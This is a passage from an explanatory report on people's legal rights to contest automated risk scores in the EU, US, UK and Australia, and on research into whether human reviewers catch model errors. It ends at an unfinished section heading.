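| EU: copy of one's data | Anyone, from any organisation that holds data about them | The data and where it came from | Probably, unless an exemption applies |
| EU: explanation of an automated decision | The person concerned, from the organisation responsible for the decision | How the system used their data | Only if the explanation mentions the record |
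| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | A person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system, from its user | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Possibly |
| US: reasons for refusing credit | An applicant, from the lender | The main reasons | No, but it could show which record to check |
| Colorado, from 2027 | A person refused by a business the law covers | The system's role, the sources of data and how to correct errors | Probably, but the law excludes fraud prevention |
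| UK: safeguards for automated decisions | The person concerned, from the organisation responsible for the decision | Information about the decision | Depends on how much detail the organisation gives |

### Access to data in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and for the source of any data they did not supply themselves. The organisation normally has a month to answer and can't charge for a first copy. This right applies whether or not a computer made the decision, so it is probably the claimant's best option. In a 2023 case about the Austrian credit agency CRIF, the EU's Court of Justice held that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, so a general description is not enough. Once the claimant has found the false entry, she can demand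 a correction under Article 16.

The agency might object that the tax record is somebody else's personal data, since Article 15 also protects the rights of other people. But in *Nowak* (2017) the Court treated information as a person's own data if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The agency used this record to assess the claimant, so she has a good argument that it is now her data too. The agency could black out the stranger's name, and the employer and amount would still be enough for her to see that the income was not hers.

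National laws can restrict these rights to protect tax collection, social security or criminal investigations. A benefit agency may therefore be able to withhold data that a lender would have to provide.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least for the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, as is common for public agencies, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

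In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice limited organisations' ability to avoid Article 22 by adding a human at the last step. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

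The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's decision counted, neither company would have to explain anything useful, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA didn't decide on the loan.

The same reasoning probably applies if a caseworker stops the claimant's payments because she scored 75, even though one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision. It probably doesn't apply if the caseworker investigates and reaches an independent conclusion.

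An EU agency could also copy DWP's design, in which the employee who decides never sees the score. This protects claimants from a reviewer who trusts the score too much, but they might lose the right to an explanation, because the employee cannot draw strongly on a score they have not seen. A claimant would then have to show that the referral alone affected her significantly, for example because her payments stopped while she waited.

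### Explaining the procedure actually applied

Researchers had argued since 2017 about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The Court largely settled this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that CK could require the credit agency to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data to reach the result.

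The person has to be able to understand the answer and use it to contest the decision, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every computing step meets this standard. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, which would tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. But the Court did not say who chooses which change to describe, so an agency might try to satisfy the duty by telling the claimant only about her change of address.

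The words "actually applied" may also be a problem for agencies that explain their flags with LIME, because the agencies did not use LIME's simplified formula to flag anyone. The Court did not discuss such tools, and an agency could reply that a good approximation is more intelligible than the model. But the agency should at least be able to show that the approximation is accurate for the person who asked.

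The ruling also limits the use of trade secrecy to withhold an explanation. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person can see. National law can't replace this with a general rule that trade secrets always take priority. The claimant might still receive only a summary, but the authority or court would have seen the information left out of it.

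The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025. Its rewording of Article 22 would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Another change would let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. An agency could try to use this change to refuse a request from someone who wants her file to fight a fraud accusation, although the Court held in 2023 that a patient could demand his medical records to sue his dentist. These proposals were in a separate bill from the AI Act amendments adopted in July 2026.

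### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person asks the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would help people even when a caseworker made a real contribution to the decision.

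The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems in the first three sections of Chapter III. It did not postpone this right, which is in Article 86 of Chapter IX and has applied since 2 August 2026.

This leaves a gap until December 2027, because Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is one of the postponed provisions. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so nobody can use Article 86. An applicant could answer that the legislature left Article 86 in force and that Annex III already identifies the systems. The applicant's reading gives the unchanged date some purpose, but a court could accept either reading. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is also postponed, so some people may have a right to an explanation without knowing that such a system was involved.

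The coverage also has gaps. Annex III includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud. It includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or to reduce or reclaim them, but the claimant's agency might argue that its software isn't covered because it only selects files for investigation. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a person covered by *Dun & Bradstreet* may have to rely on the GDPR instead.

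### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that refuse credit to state their specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. A lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. The official commentary says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

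A reason can still be very short. The lender may write "length of residence" without explaining whether it was too long or too short, and the sample form includes "unable to verify income". If a lender used the claimant's file and gave her the second reason, she would know which input to check, but she wouldn't see the other person's tax record.

The commentary accepts more than one way to select the reasons. A lender can compare an applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for employment and 20 for income. People who only just passed average 12 and 30, so compared with them, her weakest factor is income. All applicants average 25 and 32, so compared with them, her weakest factor is employment. In a model with a dozen factors, the choice of comparison could determine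 which four she hears about. Choosing a reference population in SHAP raises the same problem.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by arguing that its model is too complicated to explain. In a 2023 circular, it added that a lender can't just pick the closest item on the sample form if the real reason is something else. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and has since enforced the rules more leniently, so an applicant would be unwise to rely on the circulars alone. She can rely instead on the statute and Regulation B, which require specific reasons and make no exception for complex models.

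If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to tell her which agency supplied the report. She can then get a free copy, check it for false records, and dispute any mistakes.

### Secret scores in American courts

Those credit laws don't cover a prison sentence or a job evaluation. People who challenge a government body's score often rely on the constitutional right to due process, which requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Two cases show how differently courts can treat a secret score.

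A Wisconsin judge considered scores from COMPAS, the commercial system that ProPublica audited, when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The company refused to reveal how it weighted the inputs. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis had seen his scores and could check the inputs because they came from his own answers and public records. The judge had also given other reasons for the sentence. The court ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings about the system's secrecy, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin, and concerns that COMPAS rated minority offenders as higher risk.

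In 2017, a federal judge in Texas ruled that Houston teachers could take a due-process claim against their school district to trial, because they had no meaningful way to make sure that the scores it used to decide which teachers to dismiss were right. A private company calculated the scores from students' test results with secret software, and the teachers could not reproduce them. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but did not check the scores itself. It also would not correct an individual teacher's score, because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district and might change everyone else's scores. After the ruling, the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

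Both courts asked whether people could detect a mistake. It was enough for Loomis to be able to check his inputs, but the teachers needed to be able to check the calculation. Access to the inputs would be enough for the invented claimant, but it would not help someone whose file was correct and whose score was wrong because of a programming error.

The Houston judge also said that the company could keep its software a trade secret, but that the district would have to stop using the scores in this way if the secrecy made the procedure unfair. This seems a sensible approach for public bodies, because they don't have to choose between forcing a supplier to publish its code and making someone accept an accusation that can't be checked. It had limited legal force, however, because the case ended before trial and neither ruling binds courts nationwide.

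### Colorado's law in December 2026

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, is one of the more detailed American laws on automated decisions, but it would probably not help someone flagged for benefit fraud. It replaced a broader 2024 law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, insurance, housing, jobs and public benefits.

If a system materially influences a decision to refuse someone, the business has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's part in it. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can also request their data, have factual errors corrected and, where "commercially reasonable", get a human to reconsider the decision. The business doesn't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores, so the claimant could have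 the tax record removed but could not demand a change to the 75 points themselves. If the business withholds a trade secret, it must tell the person so.

Colorado's material influence requirement covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that, under the newly adopted rules, a ranking may count even if a manager reviews it and makes the final choice. California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, are narrower. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), they cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They entitle people to a plain-language explanation of the technology's purpose, its logic and how the business used its output.

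The Colorado law excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". The exclusion also mentions controls "required under state or federal law", and someone could argue that this phrase limits the whole exclusion to legally required checks. Another section lets businesses withhold information that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention programmes. That section would be largely unnecessary if the law already excluded all fraud prevention. A business would presumably argue that the exclusion does cover all fraud prevention.

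Colorado's law may not apply to state and local governments. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law said it does not, in a letter accompanying an October draft of the rules. Although the law lists public benefits among its subjects, it imposes duties on persons "doing business in Colorado", which could include a private contractor. The same draft dropped an explicit duty to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. If the adopted rules also lack that duty, federal credit law may entitle a refused borrower to more specific reasons than Colorado's law does.

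Enforcement is also uncertain. The department adopted the rules in November 2026, but they still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general before being filed and published, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court and has 28 days after the rules were adopted to ask for an order blocking the law. Under an existing court order, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court decides that request.

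People can't sue under the law, which the privacy group EPIC criticises in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Only the attorney general can enforce it. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the attorney general's office an extra $46,190, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### Safeguards in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most legal grounds, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health. They must give the person affected information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the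 result.

The Act does not specify that this information must include the inputs to a score or the reasons for it. People can still use Article 15 of the UK GDPR to request their data and meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet* but don't have to follow it, because the EU court decided it after Brexit.

The new safeguards may not help people whom DWP's advances model flags, because a member of staff makes the final decision. Whether the safeguards apply depends largely on how meaningful that employee's involvement is. A claimant could instead argue that the referral is itself a significant automated decision, but would need to show what harm it caused.

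An older exemption, in the Data Protection Act 2018, lets government departments and councils withhold a risk classification from the person concerned if disclosure would prevent the system from working effectively. It covers systems for collecting tax and for detecting fraudulent claims on public money. It doesn't cover every record behind the classification, so a British version of the invented claimant might be able to obtain the tax record but not learn that she had been flagged. The agency could try to withhold that record too under a broader exemption for preventing crime, but it would have to show that disclosure was likely to prejudice its work.

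### How far the European rights reach

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people access to most of the evidence they need to contest a decision. In their view, an explanation can include any evidence that helps someone understand the decision, including the recorded inputs, what-if queries and evidence of predictive multiplicity. They add that people's right to give their point of view should let them submit facts the system never considered. They rely partly on Recital 71, an introductory passage of the GDPR that calls for suitable statistical procedures, the correction of inaccurate data and measures to minimise errors.

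Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, so the argument is stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others.

A flagged person has a strong case for access to the recorded inputs, because Article 15 already covers personal data. An agency might object that an input such as "income mismatch" is its own analysis and not data about the claimant. In *YS* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the right of access did not cover the legal analysis in an immigration file, partly because the applicant could not check that analysis for accuracy and correct it. But a claimant can check whether an income figure is hers, and in *Nowak* the Court later interpreted personal data broadly enough to include an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers.

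A right to make what-if queries is harder to derive from the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court accepted that one way to explain a result is to show how a change in the person's data would have altered it, but it did not give people a right to test changes of their own choosing. Article 15 concerns the data an organisation holds, while a what-if query may involve data it does not hold. Companies can also object that answering many queries could reveal a proprietary model.

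The claimant may not need a separate right to make what-if queries. If she has the tax record removed under Article 16 and contests the flag, the agency can hardly reconsider her case properly without rerunning the formula on the corrected file. The new result, 25 points and no flag, is the same one a what-if query would have given. She would find it much harder to explore the model before she knew which record was false.

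A flagged person's claim to evidence of predictive multiplicity has the weakest legal basis. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people can't understand a decision without knowing how uncertain it was. An agency could reply that *Dun & Bradstreet* requires it to explain the procedure it applied, and that it never applied the 19 other models it might have trained. Training them would also cost money. If the agency has already run those models on the delivery driver's file and recorded that 7 of the 20 cleared him, he could plausibly claim that result as his personal data. But having to disclose such results would give agencies a reason not to run the other models. A legislature that wants people to have this evidence would therefore need to require agencies to produce it.

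## What human reviewers do and what they need

Many of the legal rights described so far lead to a human review of the case. A review helps the flagged person only if the reviewer can tell when a flag is wrong and has the power to remove it. The evidence on whether reviewers can tell is mixed. In one American county, staff often departed from scores that a technical fault had distorted. In several experiments, professionals accepted wrong advice even though they had the information to reject it.

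### A fault in a child-welfare tool

Call workers at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county began showing them risk scores from 1 to 20. A model uses administrative records to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove a child from the home, or how likely someone is to report the family again. If the removal score reaches 18, the system labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

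The county later discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. Deliberately showing false scores in real abuse cases would be unethical, so the fault provided a rare test. The data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those that left the workers no choice.

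| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score was mandatory, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score was mandatory, after the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed 11–15, but the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11–15, and the correct score was the same or lower | about 30% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" | 66% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |

Workers investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after the tool's launch, so the first two rows show that the tool changed which reports they investigated. But they did not always follow it. When the displayed score was too low, they investigated the report about twice as often as other reports with similar displayed scores. They investigated cases that should have been labelled mandatory as often as those correctly labelled, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

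The result is weaker for scores that are too high, which are the more harmful errors for a flagged person. Below the top band, workers investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct scores. They rejected 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels, compared with 34% of all "mandatory" labels, so they still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families. The data don't show how many of these families they would have investigated without the label.

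The workers may also never have suspected that a score was wrong. A worker who gives some weight to the call will investigate riskier families more often, whatever score the screen shows, and this would produce much the same pattern. Considering the call protects some families, but it doesn't lead anyone to repair the fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Workers heard the details of the call and could open the original records, where the information the score had missed was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers don't know whether newer staff would do as well. The tool showed only the score, without its inputs or an explanation. If it had listed the inputs, the workers might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped looking at the records.

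The hypothetical benefit claimant's score is calculated correctly from a false tax record, unlike the Allegheny scores, which were miscalculated from correct records. A caseworker who opens her file to check the score will find the same false record there. The caseworker needs a source outside the file, and the claimant is the easiest one to consult.

### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. The opposite tendency, ignoring useful advice after seeing the machine make mistakes, is *algorithm aversion*. De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research in which complicated tasks and time pressure made automation bias worse, and having to answer to others for one's decisions reduced it.

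In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. All of them could see the scans, so access to the evidence was not enough to keep wrong suggestions from misleading them.

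Training in AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. Doctors whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose recommendations had no errors. The comparison group had good advice, so the trial doesn't show that flawed advice was worse than none.

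*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system's recommendations as a fair one's. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, so someone handling one application at a time may have no way to see it. A lender therefore can't rely on its loan officers to detect a biased model.

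Some reviewers err toward leniency. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, and were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

Which tendency dominates may depend on the question. Researchers have mostly found automation bias on questions that already have an answer, such as whether an engine has failed, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. If that holds for risk flags, reviewers may trust fraud flags too much and reoffending scores too little. But fraud flags are only loosely comparable to engine failures, because an engineer can usually confirm a failure within minutes, while a caseworker may never learn whether a claimant was honest.

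### Whether explanations help people notice errors

An explanation can make people less likely to notice a model's mistake. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who saw a simple model with its weights displayed were less able than others to notice and correct a large mistake about an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Seeing how a model works can therefore distract a caseworker who has ten minutes, even though it can help an auditor who has a day to study the model.

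In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how explanations of deliberately biased models affected clinicians' diagnoses. The 457 clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without help. Predictions from a biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, the loss was 9.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The images sometimes highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have alerted the clinicians to a problem with the model.

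In the 2025 paper *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

This is consistent with earlier maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023). Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. When the maze was easy, people could check the answer without an explanation. So an agency should probably judge an explanation by how much effort it saves the person checking the flag. "Income mismatch: 35 points" gives the claimant's caseworker nothing to check. A link to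 the tax record, with the employer's name and the dates shown beside what the claimant declared, would let her find the discrepancy in a minute.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the software made them think first, for instance by deciding before they saw the advice. The participants liked these versions least, so an agency that chooses software by staff preference might reject the better design.

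DWP goes further by never showing its staff the score. This should reduce automation bias, but staff who don't know that a model selected the request can't check why it did. An agency could get both benefits by having one employee decide without seeing the score and letting a second employee see everything if the person contests the result.

### The argument that oversight protects the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies assume, so adding a human leaves the original danger in place. But having a human there makes the system easier to defend, so a government can adopt a tool that would otherwise have seemed unacceptable. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on front-line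 staff instead of the officials who bought the tool or the company that built it.

Green wants an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Green doesn't conclude that agencies should remove human reviewers.

The Allegheny results are a partial reply, because staff there limited the damage from a real fault. But those staff had independent information, experience and permission to disagree, which a policy that only requires "human oversight" doesn't guarantee. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers are fallible and argues that institutions can plan for this, for example by having several people decide together and by letting people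 challenge their decisions in court. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say that an effective overseer needs enough power over the outcome, suitable access to the facts, self-control and the right intentions.

These replies support much of Green's case, since they defend oversight only under conditions that many agencies don't meet. The remaining dispute is whether an agency has to prove that its oversight works before using a system, or can improve the oversight while using it. For flags that can stop someone's income, Green's requirement of proof first seems right, because people who are wrongly flagged could lose income while the agency improves its oversight.

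The EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias and override the output. An agency could meet the first requirement with a training course, but training may not be enough to prevent the bias, since the doctors in Qazi's trial had also taken a course.

A more direct test is to plant errors. Suppose an agency adds 40 realistic invented files with known mistakes to its reviewers' normal work, and the reviewers find 12 of them. The observed catch rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. The agency would also need to include files whose flags are correct, because a reviewer who rejects every flag would catch every planted mistake. Counting overturned flags is a poor substitute for this test, because staff might overturn the wrong ones.

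### Facts the model never had

So far the reviewer has been looking for something wrong with the score. But overruling evidence, such as the blood disorder of Yaojun, the vegan patient, can defeat a flag even when the score is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues give an exact definition. Let $X$ be the person's inputs, $E$ the additional evidence and $\tau$ the threshold. Then $E$ overrules a flag if

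$$P(Y=1 \mid X) > \tau \quad\text{but}\quad P(Y=1 \mid X, E) \le \tau$$

where $Y=1$ means that the person is committing fraud. The inputs alone warrant a flag, and the inputs together with the new evidence do not.

Suppose the income mismatch does belong to the benefit claimant, and arose because the tax office's figure covers a job she had already left. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 people with her inputs commit fraud, and that the agency flags anyone whose probability of fraud is above 10%. She sends a letter from her former employer that gives her last day at work. If 80% of honest people with her inputs could produce such a letter and only 5% of fraudsters could, then out of 100 people, 64 honest people and 1 fraudster could produce it. Her probability of fraud falls from 20% to 1 in 65, or about 1.5%, so the agency should remove the flag.

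If half the fraudsters could forge the letter or talk an employer into writing it, the result would be 10 in 74, or 13.5%, and the flag would stay. It would stay as long as more than about 36% of them could. Nobody at the agency has measured this share, and the model can't supply it because it has never processed a letter, so the reviewer has to estimate it. She can telephone the employer, compare the letter's date with a final payslip, and consider whether an honest person in this situation would have other documents that the claimant hasn't sent.

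This is why Freiesleben and colleagues expect a dispute over outside evidence to become a negotiation, in which the individual has to explain to the decision-maker why a fact should change the prediction, rather than the other way around. They compare it to a student accused of cheating who brings her professor handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay. The professor can read the drafts and judge them, even though there is no formula for how much they should count.

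They base the duty to consider such evidence on the principle of total evidence, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1947. It requires people to base their beliefs on everything they know, so the reviewer must also consider facts that count against the claimant. If the employer says by phone that the claimant still works there, the reviewer can't ignore the answer just because she suggested the call.

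The paper supports the principle with a theorem that an ideal model using $X$ and $E$ makes no more wrong decisions on average than an ideal model using only $X$. This holds for a threshold of 50%, but not for every threshold. Suppose 8% of 1,000 people are committing fraud and the threshold is 10%. The agency flags nobody and is wrong about 80 people. New evidence then divides them into 500 people with a 15% rate and 500 with a 1% rate. The agency now flags everyone in the first group, which wrongly accuses 425 people, and misses 5 fraudsters in the second, so it is wrong about 430 people.

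The evidence has still helped by the agency's own standard. A threshold of 10% implies that missing one fraudster is as bad as wrongly flagging nine people. With that weighting, the total error falls from 720 (80 missed fraudsters × 9) to 470 (425 people wrongly flagged + 5 missed fraudsters × 9). So more evidence makes decisions better for whoever chose the threshold, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of innocent people flagged.

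Freiesleben and colleagues admit that answering everyone who submits evidence could be expensive. They think answering matters most when the model predicts poorly or is very uncertain about the person. Sometimes a person has no evidence to submit. For example, a borrower who will repay her loan because she is going to win the lottery can't prove it in advance.

Human judgment can also introduce unfairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Someone worried about this may prefer a rule that no one can override.

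### Australia's assessors who can't change the result

Australia does not allow the people closest to a case to correct the result when its Integrated Assessment Tool classifies older people who need help at home. The tool classifies need, not risk, but it shows what happens under such a rule. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers. According to the national audit office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a rules-based algorithm then assigns the person a funding level, and a second algorithm sets their priority in the queue.

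Australian aged care has eight levels of ongoing funding, from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year, and a mistake of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. The article also says that the algorithm relies on experts' estimates of how much support people need, and that there is no public evidence that anyone has checked it against the care people later needed.

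Until 1 November 2025, assessors could correct the tool's results. HelloCare (2025), a trade publication, reports that official guidance from May 2025 let them accept or adjust the results, and that the software had buttons for doing so. *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that officials told a Senate hearing the government had already decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what purpose the assessors now served.

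The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises its findings. The law does not authorise assessors to replace the tool's decisions, even when they consider a result clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably and had not followed two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry. One was about explaining automated decisions and giving people a way to seek review, and the other was about independent monitoring.

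One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease. The system assigned her a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or count how many were wrong, so this case shows only how a disputed classification can affect someone.

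*Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the opposition politician David Batt, cites officials as reporting 989 requests for review in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. That is about 14 times as many per month, though people may also complain more about any new scheme. Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for 541 requests: reviewers confirmed 92 decisions, changed or cancelled 132, and rejected 102 requests as having no legal standing, while applicants withdrew the other 215. Excluding rejected and withdrawn requests, reviewers changed or cancelled 59% of decisions. People with strong cases are more likely to persist, so the share of wrong decisions among all applicants is probably much lower.

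The department defends the rule by arguing that a standard method distributes limited funding consistently and equitably. If assessors could change results, two people with the same needs might get different amounts because one had a more generous assessor, and less money would be left for others in the queue. The department also cites 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

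Consistency justifies making overrides difficult, but it is a weak reason to ban them. The tool gives the same result to people with the same recorded answers, even if their needs differ. The ban also doesn't remove assessors' judgment, because they still decide how to record what they see. An assessor who can't correct an absurd result may be tempted to change the answers until the tool gives a better one. That would still be an override, but no auditor could find it, and the file would contain false answers.

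The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the officials responsible for these decisions replace a result with their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. This is one of ten recommendations, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. However, an override depends on the judgment of the person who uses it, and UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that he also found the department had not checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications their job requires. The government would have to fix this before it could safely return the power to them.

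The department "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms should report in the first half of that year. The Ombudsman doubted whether a procedure announced in July, which lets assessors refer wrong decisions to the department, would be enough. That procedure leaves the decision with someone who hasn't met the applicant, and an assessor has to think a case is worth the extra work. In November a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to allow overrides, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

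Allegheny's procedure for its highest scores would be a reasonable compromise. An assessor could change a result with a written reason and a supervisor's approval, and the department could publish how often each assessment organisation does so and for which groups. Workers in Allegheny still rejected a third of the "mandatory" labels under such a procedure, so the extra step did not make the labels binding.

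### What a reviewer needs

Of everything reviewers need, time costs the agency the most. In the earlier example, the agency flags 610 people. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the work takes about 100 hours. If she traces every input and telephones the claimant, each case might take two hours, and all of them 1,220 hours, which is most of a year's work for one employee. An agency that can't afford this could raise its threshold and flag fewer people. If it keeps the flags and shortens the reviews, the reviewers will have little besides the score on which to base their decisions.

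Reviewers need to be independent because finding some errors embarrasses the agency or costs it money. A reviewer has reasons not to look hard if their manager has a savings target, or if they have to ask the model's developers whether the model is wrong. The table lists what each requirement can expose and what it leaves unresolved.

| What the reviewer needs | Errors it can expose | What it leaves open |
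|---|---|---|
| Every input, with its source document | A false fact or another person's record | Whether the error affected the flag |
| The replayed score | A faulty calculation, the wrong version of the model or an unrecorded manual change | Whether the inputs are true |
| What-if queries | A false input that decided the outcome | Whether the person is innocent |
| The uncertainty for this person | A flag that depends on arbitrary choices in building the model | Which of the models is right |
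| The person's own account | Misread records and facts the model never had | Whether the account is true |
| Time | Mistakes that look plausible at first sight | Facts that nobody has recorded or mentioned |
| Independence | Errors the agency would prefer not to find, including unlawful rules | Errors the reviewer lacks the skill to recognise |
| Power to overturn the flag | Repeated faults, if the agency records why reviewers overturn flags | Wrong flags that nobody asks to have reviewed |

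## Undoing an error and finding others like it

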